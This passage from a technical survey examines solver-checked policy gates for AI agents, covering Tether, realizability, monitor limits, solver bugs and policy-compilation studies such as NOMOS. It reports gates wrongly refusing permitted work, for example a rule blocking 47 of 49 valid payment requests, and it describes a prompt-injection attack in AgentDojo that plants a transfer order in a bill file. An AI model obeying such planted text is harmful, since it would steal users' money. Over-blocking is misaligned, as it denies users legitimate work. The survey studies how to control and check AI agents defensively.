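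Each copy keeps the label, so one rule about uploads covers chains of copies of any length. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Amazon's Dogwood, which matches rules against a log of past events. In Dogwood, a chain of two copies needs a different pattern from a single copy, so any fixed set of patterns misses a long enough chain. A catch-all rule would stop such chains but also block uploads of unrelated public files.

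One of Tether's invariants is that Secret data never enters the agent's context. The core of the proof resembles the payment proof. The context's label starts at Sensitive or lower. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise it, and the policy denies both when the source is Secret. When the policy permits either action, the context's new label is the higher of its current label and the source's. Both are at most Sensitive, so the new label is too.

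Sistla and colleagues use a language model to write such proofs in Lean, a programming language. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks each proof and rejects flawed ones, whoever wrote them. If the language model finds no proof, it searches for a counterexample trace within a fixed budget. They note that Z3 could do this search instead. For a policy of 24 rules, they proved seven invariants over traces of any length.

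Tether's developers also replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. In its default configuration, Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor based on a language model, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and had a 9.7% false alarm rate. These results somewhat overstate Tether's performance, because they cover only runs in which Tether could trace every action, and because the developers had refined its policy on benchmark runs.

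The proofs concern the abstract actions, so they can't reveal a mistake in translating system calls into those actions. Early versions of Tether had several gaps in this translation, including missing hard links, which give one file a second name. An attacking agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after the team fixed the gaps over three versions. Tether doesn't yet support counts or rate limits, so it couldn't express the payment total.

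### Rules that no gate can satisfy

Some policies oblige the agent to act, and these obligations can conflict with prohibitions when other systems choose the agent's inputs. Suppose the company keeps the daily limit of $1,000 and adds a rule that the agent must pay each refund as soon as the returns system marks it as due. The two rules are satisfiable together, for example on a day with one $300 refund. But if the returns system marks a $600 refund as due in the morning and another $600 refund in the afternoon, the agent must pay the second one even though doing so would exceed the limit.

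A policy is realizable if there is some way of responding that satisfies every rule whatever the inputs turn out to be. Let r₁ and r₂ be the refunds due in the morning and afternoon, and p₁ and p₂ the agent's payments. The two properties differ in their quantifiers:

- *Satisfiable*: ∃r₁ ∃p₁ ∃r₂ ∃p₂ (all the rules hold)
- *Realizable*: ∀r₁ ∃p₁ ∀r₂ ∃p₂ (all the rules hold)

The order of the quantifiers matters, because p₁ can depend on r₁ but not on r₂, which the agent hasn't seen yet. The earlier dead-end check, ∀x ∃a P(a, x), is the single-step version. If it is run only on the start of the day, it misses the refund problem, because the agent can always pay one refund of up to 1,000.

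Computer scientists did not at first separate satisfiability from realizability. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, recounts that Wolper and Emerson concluded around 1981 that a specification is realizable exactly when it is satisfiable, which is acceptable only if the environment cooperates fully. In 1988 Rosner argued that a system should meet its specification against every environment, including a hostile one, and in 1989 he showed that constructing such a system can take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Pnueli distinguishes plain contradictions from specifications that would require clairvoyance. An agent policy that would require clairvoyance is "approve exactly those payments that the customer will not dispute later". Some runs satisfy this policy, but no gate can guarantee that a run will.

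Engineers have made this mistake in practice. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) gives the small example of a component whose integer output must be half its integer input. The requirement is consistent because an input of 2 works, but an input of 3 has no valid output. The same analysis found a real error that both the engineers who drafted the requirements and those who formalised them had missed. Two rules for the same value clashed when two kinds of failure occurred together, and the experts fixed this by giving the rules an order of precedence. The company could also give its rules an order of precedence and send any refund above the limit to a person.

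*Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes a classroom exercise in which six teams of graduate students specified the software of a microwave oven. All six teams proved the oven's safety requirements from their component requirements, but only one team's component requirements could be implemented. One team required the remaining cooking time to fall while the oven was cooking, and to stay the same while the keypad was enabled and no button was pressed. These rules passed a consistency check because it only checked that they could all hold in some situation.

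In Gacek and colleagues' method, an exact check of n steps takes 2n alternations between "for all" and "there exists", which they found beyond the solvers of the time even for small cases. Their practical version tests whether every permitted trace of n steps can continue for one more step, whatever input comes next, which needs only one alternation. If this check and a similar step check from arbitrary states both succeed, the rules are realizable. If the first check fails, the rules may still be realizable, because the trace may include a bad choice that a better system would have avoided.

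For agent policies, such an alarm is probably still worth taking seriously. Suppose refunds never exceed 600 a day, but the agent may also pay optional bills from the same budget. A gate that reserved 600 for refunds could always comply. An ordinary gate allows any action the rules permit, so the agent can spend 900 on bills before a refund of 600 comes due. The practical check finds this trace, and the author can then add the reserve to the policy.

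*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) applied these checks to the requirements for a robot that helps people dress. It used FRET, a requirements tool that relies on Kind 2, a model checker built on SMT solvers. The checks found conflicting requirements, which the team revised. Some requirements included probabilities, but FRET drops these before checking, so the result doesn't show whether the robot can achieve them.

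### What a monitor can enforce

A policy may be realizable by a well-designed agent yet impossible for an external gate to enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterises exactly which policies a monitor can enforce by watching each action and terminating the run before a violation. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

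A safety property forbids some bad event. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can undo it. The daily payment limit is a safety property, and the gate can enforce it by refusing the call that would break it. "The agent eventually reports every failed payment" is a liveness property, which requires some good event. However long the agent has gone without reporting, it might still do so, so there is never a violation for the gate to prevent. Stopping the agent would guarantee that no report arrives.

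A deadline doesn't fully solve the problem. If the agent must report within an hour, a violation occurs at a definite time, but the gate can't prevent the deadline from passing. It can, however, enforce a related safety property by blocking further payments after a failed one until the agent has reported the failure. This doesn't guarantee a report, but it limits the damage if the agent fails to make one.

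Basin and colleagues note that later researchers studied monitors that can also insert or suppress actions. Such a gate could send the report itself if it has the necessary data and the reporting service is available. The second condition can be a serious obstacle. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes an arbiter that must answer requests for a shared resource, while an outside signal determines when anyone may access it. If the signal never allows access, the arbiter can't grant any request.

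Tether has the same limits as Schneider's monitors. Sistla and colleagues add that Tether can't precisely enforce properties that compare several runs, such as the requirement that an agent's public output would be the same if a secret were different. A single run doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, so Tether uses labels as a cautious substitute and sometimes blocks harmless actions.

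### Which questions a solver can decide

A class of formulas is decidable if some method always ends with the correct answer for every formula in it. Whether a policy falls into such a class depends on the operations its rules use:

| Operations in the rules | Example | Does a method exist that always answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed values, yes-or-no facts, integers of fixed size | action = PAY | Yes, since there are finitely many cases |
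| Sums and comparisons of numbers | total + amount ≤ 1000 | Yes |
| Products of real-valued variables | amount × rate ≤ 1000 | Yes, but the known methods can be extremely slow |
| Products of integer variables without limits | quantity × price ≤ 1000 | No |
| Joining strings and matching simple patterns | recipient ends in "@example.com" | Yes, but adding lengths leads to a long-open problem, and adding conversion to numbers can make it impossible |
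| "For every" over unlimited collections, with arbitrary functions | every file has an owner who approved it | No |

"No" means no single method can decide every formula of this type, though Z3 may still solve a particular one immediately. A "yes" doesn't guarantee an answer in reasonable time. For example, if quantity and price both have declared ranges, there are finitely many cases and the question becomes decidable, but the solver may still run out of time on large ranges.

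Policy authors can often avoid the difficult operations. A rule that multiplies an amount by a fixed exchange rate stays in the second row of the table, because only one factor varies. If there are five possible rates, the author can write a case for each. String rules are harder to simplify. Ordinary code could check the recipient's address and pass the solver a yes-or-no variable called `internal`, but the proof would then assume that this code is correct. A careless check might mark an address such as "finance@example.com.attacker.net" as internal.

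Quantifiers cause a different problem. Z3 often handles "for every x" by substituting particular values or expressions for x and looking for a contradiction. Finding one proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, but if Z3 hasn't found one, it may still exist, so the search can continue indefinitely or end in "unknown". When x has only a few possible values, such as the four actions in the check for dead ends, writing out each case avoids this problem.

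### "Unknown" in a deployment pipeline

A pipeline that checks policies before deployment should treat `unknown` and timeouts as failures, and keep the previous policy in force while somebody simplifies the rules, raises the time limit or decides to accept the risk. When the solver searches for a violation, `sat` means it found one, so a programmer may write a script that rejects the policy on `sat` and accepts it otherwise. That script would also accept every policy the solver could not decide, so it should accept only on `unsat`.

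Some queries, such as "does the policy ever permit a deletion?", should return `sat`, so the script needs to record the expected answer for each query. When the solver returns `unknown`, the SMT-LIB command `(get-info :reason-unknown)` may show whether it ran out of time or couldn't handle the formula. A time limit in seconds can make the same policy pass on one machine and fail on another. Using the same solver version and random seed, and limiting computation steps instead of time, makes the result easier to reproduce.

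### Wrong answers and checkable proofs

Solvers are large programs and have bugs. Researchers look for them by fuzzing, or generating huge numbers of test formulas and comparing the answers of different solvers or versions. The most serious errors are soundness bugs, where a solver returns `unsat` for a satisfiable formula or the reverse. Another kind is the invalid-model bug, where the solver correctly returns `sat` but gives an assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula.

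Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Once4All*, used a language model to write programs that generate pieces of formulas, and inserted them into formulas that had triggered bugs before. They ran about ten million tests and reported 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, of which the developers confirmed 43 and had fixed 40. The reports covered 35 crashes, six invalid assignments and four soundness bugs, three in Z3 and one in cvc5. Most of the confirmed bugs affected only development versions, but three in Z3 had gone unnoticed for over six years.

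Earlier campaigns found many more. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) reports 819 confirmed bugs, including 184 soundness bugs, found within a year in Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) reports 29 critical bugs across seven solvers. These counts don't measure the chance of a wrong answer about a real policy, because the test formulas were designed to provoke errors. A policy with listed actions and small integers is probably at less risk than one that uses a new string feature. But the 2020 bugs affected most types of formula, including plain integer arithmetic, so even simple policies carry some risk.

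For a safety check, a false `unsat` is the dangerous error, since it lets a faulty policy pass. A false `sat` is easier to catch because the solver prints an assignment, and a short script can check whether those values break the invariant under the rules. An `unsat` answer comes with no such example. For a small policy, the author can confirm it by trying every case. For a larger one, a second solver provides some protection, unless both have the same bug.

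A proof certificate offers stronger protection. The solver prints the steps by which it reached `unsat`, and a separate, much smaller program checks each one. In the induction step for payments, the certificate would contain an argument like this:

1. The new total exceeds 1,000, and it equals total + amount.
2. So total + amount exceeds 1,000.
3. The rule requires total + amount ≤ 1,000, which is a contradiction.

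The certificate would treat other actions similarly. The checker only has to confirm that each line follows, so it doesn't need the solver's search methods or most of its code. If a bug in the solver leads to a false `unsat`, the certificate should contain a step that fails the check. Z3 and cvc5 can both produce proofs, although support varies with the type of formula. The user also needs a checker that accepts the solver's proof format.

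In *LLM2SMT* (2026), a coding agent wrote an entire SMT solver for one theory, and the result solved nearly as many test problems as Z3 and cvc5. The solver also produced proofs for Lean to check, which reduces the need to trust the agent that wrote it. Getting the solver to produce proofs was the hardest part of the project and took significant human guidance. It still failed to produce them for some problems. A pipeline that requires a checked proof would have to treat those failures like "unknown", even when the solver's answer was correct.

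Like any other proof, a certificate covers only the formula that the solver received, so it can't reveal a mistranslated rule.

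## Studies of how accurately written policies become constraints

Most policies for agents start out as ordinary prose, and someone, often a language model, has to translate them into constraints before a solver can check them. The solver can't certify this translation, known as formalisation, because it receives only the resulting formula. Suppose the back-office company's handbook reads: "Payments to new suppliers and refunds above $1,000 need approval." The limit may apply to refunds alone or to both kinds of payment. If `kind` is NEW_SUPPLIER, REFUND or OTHER, the two readings are:

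- *Strict*: [kind = NEW_SUPPLIER ∨ (kind = REFUND ∧ amount > 1000)] → approved
- *Lenient*: [(kind = NEW_SUPPLIER ∨ kind = REFUND) ∧ amount > 1000] → approved

Each formula is free of contradictions and permits at least one payment, so both pass the consistency checks described earlier. But if the agent tries to send $400 to a new supplier without approval, the strict version blocks the call and the lenient one allows it. Given both versions, a solver can find this payment with the same query that compares an old policy with a new one. It can't do so if the translator writes down only one version, and even with both, only someone at the company can tell which is right.

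### Ambiguous clauses

Real policies also contain ambiguous sentences. In the airline policy of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent must "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes)" before it updates the booking database. If the agent describes three changes and the customer says yes once, the customer may have confirmed all three or only the first. *NOMOS* applied both readings to the same recorded tool calls of an agent without a gate. It found that 66.3% of the agent's state-changing calls broke the policy if every change needed its own confirmation, compared with 36.8% if one yes covered the whole batch. More than two-fifths of the apparent violations under the stricter reading therefore disappeared under the looser one.

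The developers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of 160 calls from the airline and retail tasks, and compared its verdicts with those of hand-written rules. The two disagreed on 77 calls. In 30 of these, the model got the facts wrong, for example by treating a booking made 23 hours earlier as older than 24 hours. But 43 disagreements were about the meaning of the confirmation clause, so a more accurate judge would not have settled them. Of these, 24 were about whether one "yes" covers several actions, and 19 were about the requirement to list the details first, which the hand-written rules leave out because a program can't check it.

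The choice of variables can also introduce errors. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets her band members download her new album. If the translator gives each user a text field called `role` and requires it to equal "band member", a member of any band can download the album. No later check can detect this mistake, because the variables can't distinguish her band from any other. The correct version links each album to a band and each band to its members.

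### What NOMOS found in compiled rules

The most detailed count of formalisation defects comes from *NOMOS*, which the company Corners described in a preprint in October 2026. Corners keeps the compiler and the gate proprietary, but it has published the rules it enforced and the reports from its compilations. The compiler works in four passes:

1. *Parse*: ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
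2. *Extract*: a language model proposes rules for each clause. It may only fill in the form "block when ⟨condition⟩", choosing the condition from a fixed vocabulary, and name the tools to which the rule applies. It does this five times.
3. *Resolve*: ordinary code checks each proposed rule, or candidate, against the tool definitions and two tables. One table lists the tools that can lift each condition's block, and the other lists the arguments each condition reads. The code repairs or rejects faulty candidates, then keeps those that won a majority of the five runs.
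4. *Materialize*: the compiler writes out the remaining rules along with the sentences they came from.

People prepare a vocabulary of 34 named conditions in advance for the three τ²-bench domains. Each condition is a small program, such as one that tests whether a booking is in basic economy. An earlier version let the model write rules freely, and some rules were backwards, so they blocked the case the policy permitted. Giving the rules a fixed form eliminated this error.

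The third pass found these defects:

| Defect | Airline policy (79 candidates) | Retail policy (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule applies to all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Condition reads an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever lift the block | 5 | 0 |
| Rule demands confirmation for mere lookups | 5 | 0 |
| Rule blocks the tool that would lift the block | 0 | 4 |
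| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

No candidate failed because it named a nonexistent tool. The percentages are of candidates, and they overstate the share of clauses the model got wrong because the same clause can produce a faulty candidate in each of the five runs. After merging duplicates and dropping minority candidates, the compiler kept ten airline rules and five retail rules.

The four self-blocking candidates came from a retail clause that tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookups that perform the authentication, until the customer was authenticated, so the agent could never have used any tool. The compiler exempted the two lookups and kept the rule for the other tools.

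A larger, frontier model made similar mistakes. Six of the 91 candidate rules it proposed for the airline policy referred to an argument that the tool lacked. Another rule required authentication for all 14 tools, although the airline domain has no authentication tool. A check at loading time dropped this rule, which would otherwise have made the gate refuse every call.

To test the effect of removing verification, Corners extracted a new pool of candidates, froze it, and ran the third pass on it with different checks switched off. With every check on, the compiler produced eight airline rules and four retail rules, all of which could function. With every check off, it produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not function, and five retail rules, three of which could not. The test counts a rule as unable to function if it has one of three defects that the checks look for, so the perfect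 score with the checks on is unsurprising. The failure rate with the checks off, more than half in each domain, is more informative. The test does not count rules that function but impose the wrong constraint as failures.

Corners replays recorded conversations to find some of those rules. For each rule and tool, it measures how many calls the rule would have refused in conversations that the benchmark scored as successful. One telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is when the agent should send them. The rule passed every structural check, but in the replay it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition would have refused none of the 44 calls to a tool for resuming a customer's phone line, so the error was in applying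 it to payment requests.

This is the only error that the replay test has caught. Corners flags any rule that refuses at least 90% of such calls, a threshold it chose with this case in mind. No rule in the airline and retail domains reached the threshold, though one refused five of the six calls in its sample. The rules in these domains included one that wrongly prohibited cabin changes in basic economy, but it refused too small a share of calls to be flagged.

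The compiler can also miss a clause entirely. It proposed rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. For example, it proposed no rule about which card may receive a refund. Checking the finished rules or replaying refusals cannot reveal such an omission, because there is no rule to examine.

### Defects that need a joint check

*NOMOS* claims that every kind of structural defect its developers observed can be detected without a prover, solver or language model. This is true of the defects in the table, since comparing lists of names finds each of them. But it works partly because the rules contain so little. Any number or logical connective is inside the program for a named condition, which the checks don't examine, so they would miss the earlier clash over user levels. The claim also covers only the defects observed in two small policies.

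They acknowledge that two rules can each pass the deadlock check and still deadlock together. Suppose the back-office company requires its agent to verify a customer's identity before opening the customer's record, and to open the record before verifying the identity. Each rule passes alone because it doesn't block the tool that would satisfy it. Together, however, the rules block both tools from the start of the conversation, and neither tool can run to unblock the other. Corners built a two-rule file of this kind from the compiler's vocabulary, and the gate loaded it without reporting an error.

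Finding this deadlock requires checking all the rules together, but not necessarily with a solver. A short program could start with the tools that no rule initially blocks, add every tool whose conditions can be met using the tools found so far, and repeat until it finds no more. The agent can never use the remaining tools. This method works if facts such as "the agent has opened the record" stay true once established.

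Solvers become useful when the conditions involve numbers or interact in more complicated ways, as the three departments' rules about approvers do. Whether a rule is redundant or an invariant holds also depends on all the rules together.

The compiler checks rules against each other in only one case, when two rules require incompatible order statuses before the same tool call. If the gate finds such a conflict when loading a rule file, it detaches the tool from both rules. This removes the contradiction but also both restrictions, so someone should review the tool before deployment.

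### Formalising a policy twice

A second translation of a policy might give the solver something to compare the first against. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) formalises each excerpt of a procedural manual in two different ways and uses Z3 to search for traces on which the versions disagree. It uses the results to grade agents rather than to run a gate, but the translation problem is the same.

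One of their manuals covers buying office hardware. In a sample task, an employee wants a monitor that the warehouse has in stock, so the agent should have a warehouse worker fetch it and must not create a purchase order. A language model writes a list of checks for this task, covering which calls the agent must or must not make and in what order. Separately, it writes a "world model" of the excerpt, which lists what has to be true before each tool is called and what becomes true afterwards. For example, the agent may assign a warehouse worker only if the item is in stock.

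Ordinary code turns both versions into formulas over traces of up to 16 calls, and the comparison then runs in two directions:

1. Z3 looks for a trace that satisfies the checks but breaks the world model. Negating the whole world model would be too crude, because Z3 could then return traces that break it in irrelevant ways. The query therefore requires the trace to break a precondition of some tool that the checks mention, and to respect everything else. If the checks leave out a step that the world model requires before such a tool, Z3 returns a trace that skips the step.
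2. For each check, Z3 looks for a trace that the world model permits and that violates only this check. Such a trace suggests that the check is too strict, or that the world model is too permissive.

A language model examines each conflict and decides which version to edit. For the first kind of conflict, this process runs for up to five rounds, and any unresolved cases go to a person.

The formulas themselves show how easily a translation can drift. For the requirement that assigning a worker must follow an inventory check, Anand and colleagues give this formula, where tᵢ is the i-th call and h is the maximum length of the trace:

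⋁ over 0 ≤ i < j < h of (tᵢ = check_inventory ∧ tⱼ = assign_warehouse_picker)

The formula is true if at least one inventory check comes before at least one assignment. A trace that assigns a worker, checks the inventory and then assigns a worker again therefore satisfies it, although most readers would probably say the first assignment broke the rule.

The pipeline generated 703 test cases from six manuals, and 297 of them passed the automatic comparison. Anand and colleagues inspected all 297 and kept 285, dropping a few for practical faults such as requiring an exact string. They did not review the cases that failed. The share of cases kept, 41%, is not an accuracy rate, because one mistake in either version can make a case fail, and more rounds of repair might have saved some of the failed cases.

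Passing is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the two versions may agree only because the model edited one to match the other. If the world model omits a rule, Z3 will flag a correct check based on that rule as too strict, and the model may then delete the check. GPT-5.4 also wrote both versions and judged the conflicts, so the versions were not independent in the way that two experts' versions would be. Anand and colleagues report finding no case in which both versions contained the same hallucination. This is encouraging, but they were inspecting their own benchmark, and a subtle misreading is harder to notice than an invented rule.

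### What the accuracy figures measure

Measuring the accuracy of a translation requires a correct version to compare it with. To build 200 pairs of prose and correct policies, Vatsa and colleagues generated structured specifications, compiled each into a policy in Amazon's Cedar language, and had a language model rewrite the specification as prose. A system under test then received the prose and the list of variables, and had to recover the policy. A solver checked whether the recovered policy permitted exactly the same requests as the original.

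A language model that translated the prose directly wrote policies equivalent to the correct ones in 132 of 200 cases. With AutoCedar, the same model got 178 right. AutoCedar divides the text into small conditions, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves each one. Ordinary code then uses the approved conditions to compute which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. The model then writes a policy, and a solver checks it against these requirements and returns a counterexample if the policy fails.

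The 89% success rate probably overstates how well the method would do on a company handbook. Each text in the test began as a precise specification, so it had one intended meaning, and the system was given suitable variables. In a second test, AutoCedar worked from real requirements documents and had to choose its own variables. Its variables could express 270 of 316 requests with known answers, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly, so most of its failures came from its choice of variables. Direct translation could express 253 and got 109 right.

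Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, also translated a policy into Cedar, but had no correct version to compare it with. They work for Sondera, which develops software for enforcing such policies. They translated a synthetic policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. Hong and colleagues had written it with help from a language model and had hand-coded 23 of the rules. In Sondera's pipeline, one model drafts the Cedar rules, Cedar's tools check them for syntax errors, conflicts and rules that have no effect, and a second model judges whether they match the text. Mondl and colleagues call the result formally verified, but their evidence that the rules match the text is the second model's judgement.

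They conclude that their pipeline covers substantially more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded rules, but they don't say how many of the 88 it covers. Their evidence comes from replaying recorded agent runs. With one set of tools, the Cedar policy blocked 57.7% of the runs, while Hong and colleagues' rules had found violations in 23.0%. However, a policy that blocked every run would score higher on this measure, and the Cedar policy blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The paper describes its block rate as consistently higher than the earlier violation rate, but it was lower in the two conditions with the agent's original tools, at 30.3% against 39.0% and 72.0% against 78.0%.

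The comparison also mixes two sources of rules. Of the 29 prohibitions that blocked at least one call, 15 came from the policy's text. The other 14 came from Hong and colleagues' server code, which Mondl and colleagues had a model transcribe because the text didn't contain those constraints. Four of the policy's eight sections produced no rules because they govern what the agent says or how it reasons. Leaving these sections out is reasonable for a gate on tool calls, but it means "coverage" can't refer to the whole policy.

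Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a formalised policy, and advertises an accuracy of "up to 99%" for them. A related AWS paper, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless and colleagues, 2025), reports soundness above 99%, meaning that the system very rarely declares a statement logically valid when it is not. A cautious system can achieve this by declining to validate many correct statements, so the figure doesn't show how many correct answers the system confirms. It also doesn't measure the share of a policy's clauses that AWS translates correctly. The inputs differ from an agent's tool calls too, because the method checks static text, as Anand and colleagues note.

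### Ways to catch a mistranslation

Comparing two translations works well when an ambiguity makes them differ. Corners compiled the same travel policy twice with the same model and settings. In one version, the agent could create a calendar event only if the user had named its title and participants. In the other, it was enough for the user to have asked for any change, even an unrelated one. The policy required the user to have requested the title and participants. Comparing the two versions would have revealed the problem before deployment.

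A round-trip paraphrase instead turns the constraints back into prose. A careful paraphrase of the lenient version of the handbook rule would say "Approval is needed only above $1,000, for refunds and for payments to new suppliers." A manager who had meant the strict version would probably notice the difference. But the model might also reproduce the handbook's original sentence, which describes either formula equally well. The paraphrase would then match the source without resolving the ambiguity.

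The round trip can also start from the constraints: a model describes a policy in prose, and a language model then regenerates the policy from that description. Vatsa and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs that tested this. Models trained to reason step by step produced a policy equivalent to the original 93.7% of the time, and other models did so 45.8% of the time. Because the prose in that study was derived from a precise policy, a handbook that people wrote without one is likely to be harder to translate accurately.

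If the company's test cases include an unapproved $400 payment to a new supplier that the gate must block, the lenient version fails. A test can also expose a missing rule, such as the retail clause about refunds, if someone thinks to test a refund to the wrong card. The expected answers should come from people who know the policy. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents may generate the tests for a formalisation, but a model that has misread a sentence may repeat the misreading in its tests. The workflow also lets users review the tests and the formal specification, and the paper does not claim to have verified the whole translation.

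Of these methods, only human review can establish what the company wants, but reviewers tire of reading formulas. AutoCedar shows reviewers one condition at a time, in plain English beside the sentence it came from. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a formal specification of the policy, code that enforces it, and a Lean proof that the code matches the specification. The reviewer then only has to compare the specification with the original policy.

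People and models can still make the same mistake. The τ²-bench airline policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights, but another clause lets customers change cabin while keeping their flights, even in basic economy. *NOMOS* compiled the prohibition into a rule that blocked every call to the tool for changing flights, which also changes cabins. The hand-written rules contained the same error. When Corners compared the two sets on recorded conversations, the hand-written rules also blocked all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules blocked, including those blocked by mistake.

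Corners found the error by having a language model judge a sample of the refusals, given the full policy, and then checking the disputed ones against the text. Even that model misread the basic economy clause in one case. The general sentence seems clear by itself, but the exception is in a different clause, so anyone who translates the policy sentence by sentence is likely to make the same mistake. A solver comparing the compiled and hand-written versions of this rule would have found no difference, because both contained the error.

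## Experiments with agents running behind checked policies

Once a policy is written as rules, researchers can put a gate that enforces them in front of a live agent and count the violations that still get through. In most of these experiments, the gate prevented many violations. The experiments provide much less evidence that checking the policy with a solver first helps, because nearly all of them compare agents with a gate to agents without one.

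### Two kinds of benchmark

τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench simulate customer service. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, some for looking things up and some for changing a database, and a second language model plays the customer. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), which describes another system for keeping agents to a policy, each τ²-bench task calls either for refusing a request that the policy forbids or for making a change correctly. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the right state and satisfy some written statements about the run. It can do both and still break the policy along the way, for example by skipping a confirmation. Researchers who want a violation rate therefore have to check the recorded tool calls against rules of their own.

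AgentDojo adds prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads. It pairs ordinary tasks with attackers' goals in four simulated settings: banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work. In one pairing, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The file contains a message, supposedly from the user, that orders a transfer to the attacker's account. AgentDojo reports how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal and how often it completes the user's task, with and without an attack.

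### A gate without a solver

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four small gates by hand for τ²-bench's airline tasks. The gates block ineligible cancellations, baggage updates that break the allowance rules, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent hasn't read. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids, so without a gate nothing warns the agent or its operator of a violation.

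The gates raised the GPT-4o mini agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five runs each. A repetition with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused something. The success rate of the stronger GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues call this result only suggestive because they didn't repeat it.

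No solver checked these gates. Enforcement alone can therefore produce gains of this size, so a similar gain behind a solver-checked policy wouldn't show that the solver caused it. The CSL-Core project's test of its own gate against 22 attacks has the same limitation, because that gate runs without Z3.

Rerunning the 22 attacks with CSL-Core's Z3 check switched off wouldn't measure the check's effect. If a policy passes, the gate holds the same rules whether or not Z3 checked them, so it gives the same verdicts. *NOMOS* had the same problem with its replay test, which flagged no airline or retail rule and so left nothing to compare.

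To measure the effect of a consistency check, researchers would need a collection of draft policies, some of them faulty. They would run agents behind the original drafts and behind versions repaired to fix the problems the solver reported. They would need to record completed tasks as well as violations. If they counted only violations, a policy with a deadlock like the one in the retail authentication rule would get a perfect score, because an agent that can do nothing commits no violations.

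Reddy and colleagues also found a fault that such an experiment might miss. The gate for cancellations accounted for almost all of the gain, and all 161 of its refusals were correct. Only 5% of another gate's refusals were correct. A rule can therefore be free of contradictions and apply to real cases, yet still be wrong nearly every time it refuses a call.

### Violations in customer service

*NOMOS*, from the company Corners, tested its compiled rules live on τ²-bench with gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open-weight model, as both agent and customer. Each condition had 250 airline runs and 456 retail runs. It counted violations with separate, hand-written sets of 16 airline and 11 retail rules, to avoid grading the gate by its own rules.

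| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| The same, if one "yes" covers several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Runs that passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs that passed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

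The size of the reduction depends on how the ambiguous confirmation clause is read. If every change needs its own "yes", the airline rate fell by a factor of 26 and the retail rate by 4.5. If one "yes" covers everything the agent has just described, they fell by factors of 14 and 2.6. The reading matters even more for the last row. Under the looser reading, 47.1% of the retail runs without a gate already passed cleanly, so the gate's gain there shrinks from 6.8 percentage points to 0.7, and a gain that small could easily be chance.

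On the airline tasks, the gated agent carried out only a third as many changes as the ungated agent, because the gate refused 226 attempts. Making fewer changes can be correct in this benchmark. With Llama-3.3-70B as both agent and customer, the gated agent made 28 changes in 250 runs, yet its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, or 117 runs, so at least 89 of the successful runs changed nothing. Much of a gate's score on the airline tasks can therefore come from stopping an agent that should have refused, which makes the score weak evidence of whether the agent can finish permitted work behind the gate.

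Reddy and colleagues found that gates add little in the retail domain, where the tools already check some conditions themselves, such as whether an order is still pending. Corners' results fit this pattern. Most of the retail actions its gate blocked were changes that lacked a confirmation, and the pass rate barely changed. Of the 40 retail violations that still got through, 21 were refunds to the wrong card or exchanges of an item for itself, and the compiler had produced no rule for either.

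He and colleagues verify the agent's whole plan as well as each call. Their system, Soteria, translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language whose verifier relies on an SMT solver. The translation includes a log of the calls made so far, which is used only in the proof. At every point where the plan can end, Dafny must prove statements about this log, such as "for every cancellation, there is an earlier check that the customer had not flown, for the same reservation". Dafny also checks that every step of the plan is reachable and that each step leaves a way forward. These are the earlier checks for dead rules and dead ends, applied to a plan instead of a policy.

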